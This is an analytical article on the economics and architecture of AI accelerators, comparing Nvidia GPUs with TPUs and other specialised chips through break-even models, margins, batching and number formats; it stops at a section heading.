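# General-purpose GPUs or specialised chips: which will run frontier AI, and who will control it

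## What general-purpose and specialised mean for AI chips

An AI accelerator is a chip that speeds up the calculations of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other modern AI. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, and programmers now use them for many kinds of work in which thousands of small calculations can run at once. Other companies make chips for a narrower purpose, called application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) or specialised chips. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) has the longest history of those made for AI. The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, use both kinds. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an estimate that GPUs still bring in roughly 80% of accelerator revenue.

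People in the industry disagree about whether that lead will last. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that AI advances through new algorithms, so its developers will keep needing a platform on which they can program anything. In *Jensen Huang* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put to him the opposing view that AI repeats the same predictable calculations, so a chip that does little else should do them for less.

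### Matrix multiplication, training and inference

A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers called weights, arranged in large tables, or matrices. To process a sentence or a picture, a computer turns it into lists of numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another, with some lighter operations in between. Multiplying matrices takes a huge number of small multiplications and additions. Most of these don't depend on each other's results, so a chip can do thousands at once.

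Matrix multiplication's share of the work depends on whether one counts arithmetic or running time. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020) measured both for the training of one layer of BERT, an early language model built on the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models now use. Matrix-type operations made up 99.80% of the arithmetic but only 61.0% of the running time. Much of the remaining time went on operations that do very little arithmetic for each number they fetch from memory. The share of arithmetic is a strong argument for a specialised chip, but a chip that only multiplies matrices faster would leave much of the work as slow as before.

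Developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training sets the model's weights by running the network on vast amounts of data, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights a little each time. This takes weeks on thousands of chips. Inference runs the finished model to produce output for users.

Language model inference has two very different stages, as Ma and Patterson describe in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. This resembles training, and its speed usually depends on how fast the chip can calculate. In decode, the model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to run through the model again for every token. It also rereads the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier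 tokens, which grows as the text gets longer. The speed of decode depends mostly on memory. Because the two stages have different limits, operators often run them on separate servers. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer have increased the amount of decode work, and Ma and Patterson, who both work at Google, argue that GPUs and TPUs alike are inefficient at it.

### From the CPU to a chip with one model built in

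Chips can be placed on a scale from general-purpose to specialised, with designers giving up some flexibility at each step in return for speed, lower cost or lower energy use.

The central processing unit (CPU), the main processor of an ordinary computer, is at the general-purpose end of the range. It can run any program because it works through sequences of very simple instructions, but handling those instructions adds overhead. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, puts the energy needed to fetch and interpret one instruction at 10 to 4,000 times that of a simple operation such as an addition.

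GPUs come next. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, set a typical CPU of the time beside an Nvidia GPU:

| | CPU (Intel Xeon E5-2690v4) | GPU (Nvidia P100) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations in parallel | 28 | 3,584 |
| Clock speed | 2.6–3.5 GHz | 1.1 GHz |
| Memory bandwidth | 76.8 GB/s | 732 GB/s |
| Wait for data from the nearest memory | 5–12 clock cycles | 80 clock cycles |

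The GPU runs at a slower clock than the CPU and waits longer for any single piece of data, but it does 128 times as many calculations at once and moves almost ten times as much data per second. It therefore suits programs whose data needs can be predicted, and is a poor choice for those whose needs cannot. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is predictable in this way. Thompson and Spanuth cite Nvidia figures in which AlexNet, the network that won a 2012 image-recognition contest, runs more than 35 times as fast on a GPU. They also point out that the vast majority of software cannot run on a GPU at all.

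A TPU is more specialised. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes it as basically a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of fast memory. In one generation, a single control unit directs 2,048 small arithmetic units and four large matrix units. Using so little control circuitry for so much arithmetic makes the chip efficient but awkward for irregular work, in which the next step depends on the data. A TPU can still run many kinds of neural network, but Google gave up most other uses. Huang lists molecular dynamics, fluid dynamics and data processing among the things Nvidia's chips do besides AI.

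Some start-ups have specialised further, designing chips for a single family of neural networks. Patel and Singh name Etched and d-Matrix as designers of chips specifically for transformers. Such a chip can run different transformers, but its owner is betting that researchers will not move to another architecture. Hybrids that combine transformers with other architectures already exist, and Huang cites them as a reason to keep chips programmable.

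At the most specialised end, the Canadian start-up Taalas builds a single model into the chip's circuits. Its first product runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at 17,000 tokens a second for each user. Ljubisa Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, calls the principle "total specialization" and puts the speed at nearly ten times the previous best, for a twentieth of the cost to build and a tenth of the power. Those are the company's own comparisons. The buyer can't change the weights, apart from small add-on adjustments. Taalas also compressed them to 3 and 6 bits each, which made the answers somewhat worse than the same model's on a GPU. The model was already old at the launch in February 2026, when Simon Willison (2026) noted in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that it dated from July 2024.

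A chip is "general" or "specialised" only relative to other chips, and the usual comparison has changed. In 2018, Thompson and Spanuth treated the CPU as the general-purpose chip and called the GPU the most common type of specialised processor. By their usage, the rise of deep learning on GPUs was a success for specialised chips. In today's debate the GPU counts as the general-purpose chip, although Nvidia's data-centre GPUs contain units that only multiply matrices. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia's chips are "not as general purpose as a CPU" and compared them to Formula 1 cars, which take an expert to push to the limit. Ma and Patterson even use "ASIC" for the processor inside a GPU, though most writers on this subject reserve the word for chips from Nvidia's competitors.

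AI's earlier move from CPUs to GPUs therefore does little to settle whether general-purpose or specialised chips will run frontier AI. Supporters of specialised chips can say that AI has already abandoned the most general chip, the CPU, once, while supporters of GPUs can answer that the GPU replaced it as the specialised chip that kept the most flexibility.

Software further narrows the gap between general-purpose and specialised chips. A GPU can in principle run any neural network, but developers design their models around the hardware they have. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* states that customers should not expect a model trained on one chip to perform well on another without further work. For the model's owner, a general-purpose chip and a model tuned to it therefore form a rather specialised system.

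### Why calculation speed alone does not decide performance

Chip makers advertise peak calculation speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second (a petaFLOP/s is a million billion of them). A chip reaches that speed only if data arrives fast enough. Most accelerators keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which sits beside the processor, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which bytes travel from one to the other. Engineers combine the two limits in what they call a roofline:

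attainable speed = the smaller of (peak calculation speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

Ma and Patterson report that the calculation speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit precision rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

Google's Ironwood TPU, for example, has a peak of about 4.6 petaFLOP/s at 8-bit precision and a memory bandwidth of about 7.4 terabytes a second, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. At those rates, it can do roughly 620 operations for each byte it reads from memory. In decode at 8 bits, each weight takes up one byte, and the chip uses it for two operations per request, a multiplication and an addition. The chip therefore has to serve about 310 requests at once to keep its arithmetic units busy.

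With a 70-billion-weight model, that chip takes about 9.5 milliseconds to read all the weights but only about 0.03 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one request, so its calculators are idle more than 99% of the time. When the chip processes 310 requests together, the arithmetic also takes about 9.5 milliseconds, and the chip produces 310 tokens in the time it previously needed for one.

Serving many requests together in this way is called batching, and *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares it to a single warehouse trip that fills many orders. The chip rental for one pass through the model costs the same however many requests share it. Reiner Pope, who worked on TPUs at Google and now runs the chip start-up MatX, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Reiner Pope* (2026) that serving users without batching can cost a thousand times as much. He says a new batch starts about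 every 20 milliseconds, full or not. At worst, a request just misses one batch, waits for the next and finishes about 40 milliseconds after it arrived.

The figure of 310 is a simplification because it leaves out the KV cache, which is separate for each request. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache for Llama 3 70B takes 1.3 GB per request at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000. Even at the shorter length, 310 caches would need about 400 GB, roughly twice what one Ironwood chip holds. Operators spread large models over many chips partly to make room. Batching does not reduce the cache, which can account for most of the memory traffic when texts are long.

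The figure also assumes a dense model, one that uses every weight for every token. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their parts. The chip still has to fetch nearly all the weights for a large batch, but each request uses only a fraction of them, so the batch has to be larger. Pope multiplies the hardware's figure by the ratio of total to active weights. For a DeepSeek model with a ratio of about eight, this gives a batch of 2,000 requests or more.

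Pope starts from about 300 for most GPUs, almost the same as the TPU's 310, and this similarity matters most for the contest between general and specialised chips. Removing control circuitry makes matrix multiplication more efficient, but it does not speed up reading weights from memory. Designers who want faster decode have to change the memory, as the makers of fast-inference chips do.

Nvidia's H200, for example, has the same calculation speed as the earlier H100. Nvidia improved only the memory, from 3.35 to 4.8 terabytes a second. Software can also hold a chip far below its peak. Patel and Singh cite independent tests in which AMD's MI300X, a rival GPU, reached about 620 of its advertised 1,307 teraFLOP/s and was slower than the H100, which has a lower nominal peak. They blame AMD's less mature software. The chip-analysis site XPU.pub found in *Google Adds FP8 to Ironwood TPU; Can It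 Beat Blackwell?* that Ironwood and Nvidia's Blackwell GPU have about the same peak at 8 bits, but this tells a buyer little. Performance in real applications, XPU.pub adds, follows peak speed only roughly.

### Four meanings of "winning"

Patel and Singh call the search for a single best accelerator "ill-posed" because speed, delay, energy and cost trade off against one another. Asking who is winning the commercial race is ill-posed too, because people judge it by at least four measures, often without saying which one they are using.

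**Cost per token** is everything a chip costs over its life, including power, housing and networking, divided by the number of tokens it produces. It depends on how fast the customer wants the tokens. Dwarkesh Patel says some coding services charge six times the price for 2.5 times the speed. Huang says no platform beats Nvidia's on performance for total cost, and complains that neither Google's TPU nor Amazon's Trainium has appeared on InferenceMAX, a public benchmark. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his complaint about missing evidence is fair. XPU.pub also found that Google submits too little data to MLPerf, another benchmark, for a proper comparison.

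**Most capacity shipped.** Analysts often count capacity in H100-equivalents, which convert every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s by peak 8-bit speed. This lets them add up very different chips, but peak speed is a weak measure, especially for decode, so the total is too.

**Most profit.** Huang puts gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of making the product, at about 70% for Nvidia and 65% for suppliers of specialised chips. Sales and profits understate the importance of companies that build chips for their own use. For example, a TPU that Google uses for its search engine is not counted as a chip sale.

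**Use in training the best models.** In the same interview, Dwarkesh Patel said that "arguably two out of the top three models", Claude and Gemini, were trained on TPUs. That is good evidence that specialised chips can train the best models, but not that they did so more cheaply than GPUs would have.

A chip can rank first on one of these measures and poorly on another. Dwarkesh Patel pressed Huang on this, arguing that a large buyer's own chip can be worse than Nvidia's as long as the shortfall doesn't use up what the buyer saves on Nvidia's margin. Huang replied that the buyer would still have to pay another supplier's margin, and that at 65% this left little to save.

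## When a specialised chip pays for itself

A company that wants its own AI chip has to pay for the design before it has any chips to use. According to Thompson and Spanuth, the largest part of this cost goes on masks, the patterned plates a factory uses to print circuits onto silicon. The rest goes on engineers, design software and licences for ready-made parts of the circuit. The design cost is the same whether the factory makes a thousand chips or a million. The maker of a general-purpose chip can spread it over customers in many industries, but a specialised chip has fewer customers, sometimes only one, so it has to be faster or cheaper to recover the cost.

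### How sales of a general chip pay for the next one

Thompson and Spanuth attribute the CPU's long lead over specialised chips to a cycle that the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described in 1992. Customers buy processors, and the maker spends part of the revenue on research and factories. The next processors give more performance for the money, which attracts new customers, whose purchases fund further investment.

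The cycle for CPUs started in 1969, when the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a calculator chip and Intel designed a programmable processor that could also do much else. By one estimate, processor performance has improved about 400,000-fold since that chip came out in 1971. Between 2008 and 2017, Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and factories. While CPUs were improving at full speed, an ordinary processor could overtake a new specialised chip within a few years.

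Being general-purpose is not enough to start such a cycle. In the late 1910s the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a "home motor" for $11.50 that could drive a sewing machine and other appliances, when a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35. Today, fans and blenders each have their own motor. Thompson and Spanuth attribute this to motors not improving and getting cheaper fast enough for one design to be both powerful enough for a blender and cheap enough for a fan.

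The cycle can also run backwards, and they argue that this has happened with CPUs. CPU performance per dollar rose by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Customers then had less reason to upgrade, and in 2016 Intel's chief executive said they were replacing their PCs every five or six years instead of every four. Meanwhile, the cost of making the most advanced chips was growing by 13% a year and the chip market by 5%. The number of companies with a leading-edge factory fell from 25 to four in about 14 years. When users move to specialised chips, they leave less money for the next CPU, which gives the remaining users more reason to switch.

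Nothing like this is happening to Nvidia yet. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. Its operating expenses, which include research, rose 57% to $9.2 billion but fell from about 10% of revenue to 8%. At that rate, Nvidia spends about $1 billion every ten days, which would be a generous budget for a rival's chip design. It can also commit to buying parts on a scale few others could match. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

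But customers look for alternatives because, according to the same accounts, about 67 cents of every dollar of revenue was operating profit. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, users left the CPU because it improved too slowly. The model does not account for the possibility that users could leave a GPU that improves quickly because it costs too much.

### Thompson and Spanuth's break-even rule

The model compares one specialised chip with a series of general chips that cost the same in total. Pu is the general chip's performance today, and Ps is the specialised chip's. The series lasts T years, and each chip in it is better than the one before.

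Over those T years the specialised chip, which never changes, does an amount of work equal to Ps × T. The general chips start at Pu and grow. If they improve by a fraction λ each year (0.48 for 48%), the matching continuous growth rate is r = ln(1 + λ), and their performance after t years is Pu × e^(rt). Adding this up from now until year T gives Pu × (e^(rT) − 1)/r. The specialised chip pays if it does at least as much work. Dividing both sides by Pu × T gives the rule:

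Ps/Pu ≥ (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

The right-hand side is the average performance of the general chips over the whole period, as a multiple of today's.

T depends on price. If a buyer keeps each general chip for m years, and the specialised chip costs three times as much, the same money buys general chips for 3m years. Thompson and Spanuth assume that both makers add the same percentage markup, so the ratio of prices equals the ratio of costs. They also assume that both chips cost the same to manufacture. The specialised chip has to carry its design cost on top, divided by the number of chips made. For the general chip they add an allowance for design and other fixed costs equal to the manufacturing cost, because Intel's fixed and variable costs were about the same. The result is:

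T = (m/2) × (1 + design cost/(unit cost × volume))

Their inputs are a design cost of $30 million, a unit cost of $50 and m = 4 years. The $30 million covers the design of a chip made with older manufacturing technology. They put the design cost with the latest technology of 2018 at about $80 million. The $50 is Intel's cost of sales, about $20 billion, divided by the roughly 400 million processors it sold in 2015.

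Suppose a company orders 167,000 specialised chips. The design adds $180 to each, so a chip costs $230 against $100 for a general one. The price of one specialised chip therefore buys 2.3 general chips, enough for 9.2 years. If general chips improve by 48% a year, their average performance over those 9.2 years is about ten times today's, and the specialised chip has to be ten times as fast to match them. The same calculation gives the smallest worthwhile order for other cases:

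| Speed-up from specialising | General chips improve 48% a year | General chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| 10 times | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

They consider a tenfold speed-up realistic, based on the applications that Google ran on its first TPU. For a chip with that speed-up, the slowdown in CPU improvement cut the number that must be ordered for the chip to pay for itself by more than four-fifths.

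The right-hand column is too favourable to specialised chips, though. With an order of only 27,000, the design adds about $1,100 to a $50 chip. The same money would buy general chips for 46 years, so the specialised chip breaks even only if it stays in use that long. A realistic limit on its working life would raise the cut-offs for small orders considerably, but would hardly affect the bottom-left cell, where T is just over three years.

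Software adds another cost, because programs written for a CPU must be rewritten to run on a specialised chip. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that a programmer paid $75,000 a year, plus 30% for taxes and benefits, writes five lines an hour, which comes to $11 a line. Rewriting a program of 100,000 lines would then cost about $1 million, and rewriting the 45 million lines of Microsoft Office about $500 million. Spread over 27,000 chips, the Office rewrite would add more than $18,000 to the cost of each $50 chip. A company that has paid to move its software to a specialised chip would have to pay again to move back, so it may stay even if general-purpose chips start to improve quickly.

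### The rule applied to the AI chips of 2026

AI accelerators cost far more to make than the chips in the model. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of a GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. High-bandwidth memory costs $2,900 and the packaging that joins the parts together costs $1,100, while the processor itself makes up less than 15% of the total. The estimate leaves out research and development.

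Design costs are harder to estimate. *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs*, on the website Live in the Future, uses $500 million as the cost of designing a custom AI chip, a round number that is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Doubling it to $1 billion leaves some room for software and failed designs.

Volumes have grown even more than costs. Epoch AI's calculation assumes that Nvidia ships 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell units. *TPUv7*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), describes an order from one customer, Anthropic, for a million TPUs, Google's specialised chips.

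A $1 billion design cost spread over a million chips adds $1,000 to each chip's $6,000 unit cost, and T is then 2.3 years. If GPUs improve by 48% a year, the specialised chip has to start out 1.6 times as fast. Making ten million chips, or getting the design for free, would lower this only to 1.5 times. Even spending $500 million on rewriting software would add only $500 to each of a million chips. The design cost is therefore no longer the main obstacle for anyone who needs millions of accelerators.

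How fast GPUs improve matters much more. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in manufacturing, now yields about 25% a year, but that Nvidia's customers can expect the cost of a token to fall tenfold every year. If GPUs improve by 25% a year, a specialised chip needs to be 1.3 times as fast as today's GPU to pay for itself. If they double each year, it needs to be 2.5 times as fast. If they improve tenfold each year, it would have to be 40 times as fast, and hardly anyone would design one.

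Huang's tenfold figure is a sales promise, and much of the gain comes from new algorithms and better software, some of which owners of other chips can use too. The rule also exaggerates the advantage of a fast-improving GPU. Under the rule, the GPU's buyer always has the newest performance, despite buying a new chip only every four years, while the specialised chip doesn't improve until the end of the period. But Google, for one, keeps releasing new TPUs.

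The assumption of equal markups causes a more basic problem. Suppose Nvidia sells its $6,000 GPU for $20,000 and a large buyer gets its own chip for $7,000. At those prices, T falls to 1.4 years, and the cheap chip still has to be 1.33 times as fast (again with GPUs improving by 48% a year). However low the price, the model can't show a slower chip winning, which is what buyers of custom chips mostly hope for. The model balances the two budgets by changing how long the comparison lasts, so a chip at a third of the price is in effect thrown away after a third of the time.

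### The dispute over margins

It is simpler to keep both chips for the same number of years and compare performance per dollar. The custom chip then breaks even when

custom chip's performance/GPU's performance = custom chip's cost/GPU's cost

If it costs 60% as much as the GPU, it can be up to 40% slower.

Dwarkesh Patel used this reasoning in an April 2026 interview with Huang, who then ran Nvidia. Patel put the tolerable shortfall at 70%, the same as Nvidia's margin, and Huang objected that suppliers of custom chips take a 65% margin themselves. Huang has since stepped down, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, is interim chief executive, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

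Suppose, for illustration, that a GPU and a custom chip each cost $6,000 to make. The price is the unit cost divided by one minus the gross margin, so the GPU sells for $20,000 at a 70% margin and the custom chip for $17,143 at a 65% margin. The custom chip can therefore be 14% slower than the GPU and still break even. If the buyer instead deals directly with the factory, it pays $6,000 per chip plus $1 billion of design spread over a million chips, for a total of $7,000 each. The custom chip can then be 65% slower than the GPU and still break even.

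Patel's 70% is close to right for a company that pays no supplier's margin, and Huang's reply is good if the supplier charges the full 65% on everything. In between, if the supplier takes its 65% on only half of the manufacturing cost and passes on the rest, mostly memory, without a markup, the chip costs $11,571 and can be 42% slower and still pay for itself.

Google's arrangement with Broadcom, which helps design the TPU and sells it to Google, seems to fall in this middle ground. Dylan Patel and colleagues write that Broadcom earns a high margin on the silicon, but Nvidia earns an even higher one on the whole system, including the CPUs, switches and cables around the GPU. They estimate, from their own model rather than audited figures, that a TPU costs Google about 44% less to own than a GPU in one of Nvidia's GB200 servers. If that is even roughly right, a buyer can save a good deal while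 still paying another company's margin.

Huang's round figure of 70% for Nvidia's gross margin also favours his argument, because the actual margin was 74.8% in the latest quarter. A few points make a large difference at this level because the price is the chip's cost divided by the share left after the margin. With margins of 75% for the GPU and 65% for the custom chip, the custom chip can be 29% slower and still break even, twice as much as with Huang's 70%. Nvidia expects a margin of 71–72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer, which would reduce the 29% to about 19%.

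Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's margin on the chip alone at about 80%. This fits the $30,000 to $40,000 price that Huang gave for a Blackwell chip, according to TechRadar, and a separate estimate by the investment firm Raymond James that the chip costs more than $6,000 to make. But Nvidia mostly sells Blackwell chips as part of larger systems, and Epoch AI notes that it probably earns a lower margin on those. The 65% figure for custom chips comes only from Huang, who offered it as a rough number.

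### Power, housing and late delivery

So far the example leaves out power, housing and networking, and these costs favour the faster chip. An owner who needs twice as many slow chips to do the same work also has to house and power twice as many. The table adds the same illustrative amount to each chip over its life and shows how much slower the custom chip can then be:

| Power, housing and networking per chip | Custom chip bought at a 65% margin | Custom chip bought at cost |
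|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% | 65% |
| $10,000 | 10% | 43% |
| $30,000 | 6% | 26% |

The bottom right-hand figure is close to an independent estimate. The online essay *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* concludes from the reported prices of large computing contracts that capacity without Nvidia's chips might cost at most 25% less, other things being equal.

Power, housing and networking costs may well differ between the two chips. If they were $20,000 for the custom chip in the bottom row and $30,000 for the GPU, a buyer getting the custom chip at cost could accept one that was 46% slower instead of 26%. Energy efficiency can therefore be worth as much to a buyer as a large part of Nvidia's margin. Huang maintains that Nvidia's systems produce more tokens per watt than any others. If he is right, the table overstates how much slower a custom chip can be and still be worth buying.

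Thompson and Spanuth's concern with the pace of improvement also applies here, because a custom chip that arrives late has to compete with a newer GPU. If a custom chip exactly matches the current GPU but arrives a year late, while GPUs improve by 48% a year, it will be 32% slower than the GPU it has to beat. It would then not pay for itself in any row of the table for a buyer paying a 65% margin, though a buyer paying only cost would still come out ahead in the first two rows. Huang stressed this risk, pointing to Nvidia's yearly releases and the number of custom chips that their owners have cancelled. For the very largest buyers, cancellation is a smaller worry than delay. If half of all designs failed, the design cost in the example would rise from $1,000 to $2,000 a chip, and a chip bought at cost could still be 60% slower than the GPU and pay for itself, before counting power and housing.

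### What a rival chip is worth as a threat

A company can also save money with a custom chip it never uses, if the chip helps it negotiate better terms with Nvidia. Suppose the $7,000 chip is half as fast as the $20,000 GPU. Two of them do the GPU's work for $14,000, so the buyer can reasonably ask Nvidia for 30% off. On an order of a million GPUs, a 5% discount would cover a $1 billion design. But Nvidia has to believe the buyer would switch, and running costs can make switching too expensive. If power and housing cost $10,000 per chip, the two custom chips cost $34,000 to own and the GPU $30,000, so Nvidia could safely refuse.

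In the best-known claim of this kind, Dylan Patel and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its whole fleet of Nvidia chips before using a single TPU. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* describes the saving as a discount that OpenAI negotiated by threatening to switch.

The original claim is less straightforward, because it comes from SemiAnalysis's model of what the chips cost to own and depends on treating an investment as a rebate. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia prefers buying shares in its most important customers to openly cutting prices, which would lower its gross margin and alarm investors. An estimate by New Street Research, which Fortune (2025) reported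 that month, gives much the same percentage. New Street expected Nvidia to get back $35 billion in GPU purchases or leases for every $10 billion it invested, which is equivalent to a rebate of about 29%.

Nvidia gets shares for the money it invests in OpenAI, so the investment is not the same as a discount. If the shares are worth what Nvidia paid, OpenAI has sold part of itself at a fair price and its chips are no cheaper. OpenAI saves only to the extent that it could not have raised the money on such good terms elsewhere. The saving also could not have appeared on OpenAI's bills from Nvidia. Four days after the SemiAnalysis article, Fortune (2025) reported Kress as saying that OpenAI was still getting its Nvidia chips through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, and that Nvidia and OpenAI had yet to sign a definitive agreement.

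Nvidia never made the full investment. In March 2026 Huang said that $100 billion was "probably not in the cards", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026), and Nvidia's contribution was $30 billion. If OpenAI still bought the $350 billion of GPUs that New Street's ratio implies for the whole plan, the "rebate" would be about 9%. The 30% figure is best read as an estimate of what Nvidia was offering in late 2025, assuming it would invest the full amount.

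It is also hard to say how much of the offer was due to TPUs, because OpenAI had a deal with AMD and was developing its own chip. But Huang has more or less confirmed that competition was behind Nvidia's investments. He told Dwarkesh Patel that Google and Amazon had won Anthropic's business by investing in it early, when Nvidia could not, and that he would not make "that same mistake again". In the same interview he said that Nvidia does not raise its prices when demand is high, and a company that prefers steady list prices has good reason to make concessions in other forms, such as investments.

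Nvidia has since found another way to help OpenAI without cutting prices. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Nvidia would support some of the lease and power payments for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio and guarantee the value of parts of the site in case OpenAI defaulted. Such a guarantee makes it easier for the developer to borrow, and it doesn't affect Nvidia's gross margin unless OpenAI defaults. But investors noticed the risk, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5% during the day when reports in July suggested that the guarantees might reach $250 billion.

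## Nvidia: a general platform that took in specialised parts

Whether a large buyer should design its own chip depends mostly on how fast Nvidia's GPUs improve. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, showed that the peak speed of a single GPU on neural-network arithmetic rose 5,000-fold in 12 years, about a doubling every year. Better manufacturing accounted for only a threefold gain. Most of the rest came from circuits and number formats that Nvidia added for neural networks while keeping the chip programmable.

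### From CUDA to chips with parts for neural networks

Early GPUs drew images in a fixed series of steps. Nvidia first let programmers change some of those steps and then, about 20 years ago, launched CUDA, a platform for programming the whole chip. The interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) says Huang retold this history in a 2026 keynote. A CUDA programmer writes a short program, called a kernel, for a single thread of work, such as adding one number in a list to the matching number in another. The GPU then runs thousands of copies at once, each on different numbers.

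Most AI researchers never write a kernel. They work in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries: cuBLAS for multiplying matrices, cuDNN for other neural-network operations and NCCL for moving data between GPUs. The research project that became cuDNN began in late 2010, as Dally (2026) recalled in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*. About two years later, researchers trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GPUs in roughly two weeks. This is the best historical case for generality, because Nvidia had designed those GPUs for graphics and scientific computing, with no parts meant for neural networks. The researchers could use them only because CUDA would run almost any parallel program.

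Nvidia then began to add specialised parts:

| GPU | Year | Main addition for neural networks | Peak speed, trillions of operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | None | 4 |
| V100 | 2017 | Instruction for multiplying 16-bit matrices | 125 |
| Q8000 | 2018 | The same for 8-bit integers | 261 |
| A100 | 2020 | Skipping zeros | 1,248 |
| H100 | 2022 | 8-bit floating-point numbers | 4,000 |
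| B200 | 2024 | 4-bit numbers, two chips joined as one | 20,000 |

Dally attributes a factor of 32 to smaller number formats, 12.5 to instructions that each do more work, 3 to manufacturing, 2 to skipping zeros and 2 to putting two chips in one package. These factors multiply to 4,800.

Real programs gain less than this. To benefit from skipped zeros, a developer has to set two of every four weights to zero and retrain the model to recover the lost accuracy. The second chip in a B200 also uses about as much silicon and power as the first. When the V100 came out, its peak speed was about six times that of the GPU before it, but The Next Platform put the actual gain for neural networks at three times.

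### What a Tensor Core instruction does

An ordinary GPU instruction performs one multiplication and one addition for each thread. A Tensor Core, the unit that Nvidia introduced with the V100, works on whole matrices. It calculates

D = A × B + C

In the first version, all four matrices were 4×4, with 16-bit numbers in A and B and 32-bit numbers in C and D. Each of the 16 numbers in D takes four multiplications and four additions, so one instruction does 128 operations.

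The C term lets a kernel use the instruction to multiply matrices of any size. The kernel cuts the two matrices into small tiles, multiplies one pair of tiles, adds the result to a running total held in C and moves on to the next pair. Keeping the total in 32 bits limits how much rounding error builds up.

Later Tensor Cores take larger tiles. Modal's *GPU Glossary* gives the example of the HMMA.16816 instruction, which multiplies a 16×16 matrix by a 16×8 one, using 2,048 multiplications. Modal says Tensor Cores do arithmetic 100 times as fast as the GPU's ordinary cores.

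On the B200, a single thread launches the matrix instruction, and the Tensor Core carries it out while other threads fetch the next tiles. Nvidia added a separate on-chip memory to hold the running totals, according to the computer company Colfax. CRPL, a research group at the University of Delaware, tested the new instruction and found that its delay was low and hardly varied with tile size (*Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture at IPDPS 2026*).

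Programmers still write in CUDA, but nearly all the arithmetic now runs on a unit that performs only one kind of operation. A 2024 lecture slide from Stanford's parallel computing course, CS149, lists specialised hardware of this kind under the heading "Nvidia Chips Becoming More Specialized".

### Fewer bits per number

To multiply two numbers, a chip combines every bit of one with every bit of the other. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. It also halves the memory each number takes up. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) examined 47 accelerators and found that 16-bit arithmetic on Tensor Cores was about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

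The B200 can calculate with 4-bit numbers. In Nvidia's format, four bits can represent only 15 values: zero and positive or negative 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each group of 16 numbers therefore shares an 8-bit scale, and a further 32-bit scale covers the whole matrix, as Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* describes. If the largest number in a group is 0.12, for example, the chip can use a scale of 0.02 and store that number as 6. In the same group, 0.04 becomes 2. But 0.1 would become 5, which the format doesn't include, so the chip has to store it as 4 or 6, which represent 0.08 and 0.12. The 8-bit scales add half a bit per number.

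Dally's researchers found that it often helps to cut off a few extreme values and use the 15 steps for the rest. He says this makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

Dally attributes the largest gain to using numbers with fewer bits, but this is not an advantage of general-purpose chips. Google's TPUs also use 8-bit numbers, and 4-bit arithmetic is of little use for work such as simulating airflow over a wing. Future gains may also be smaller, since Dally said in 2026 that Nvidia could go below 4 bits but that the next step would be harder than the earlier ones.

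### How much a chip could save by dropping instructions

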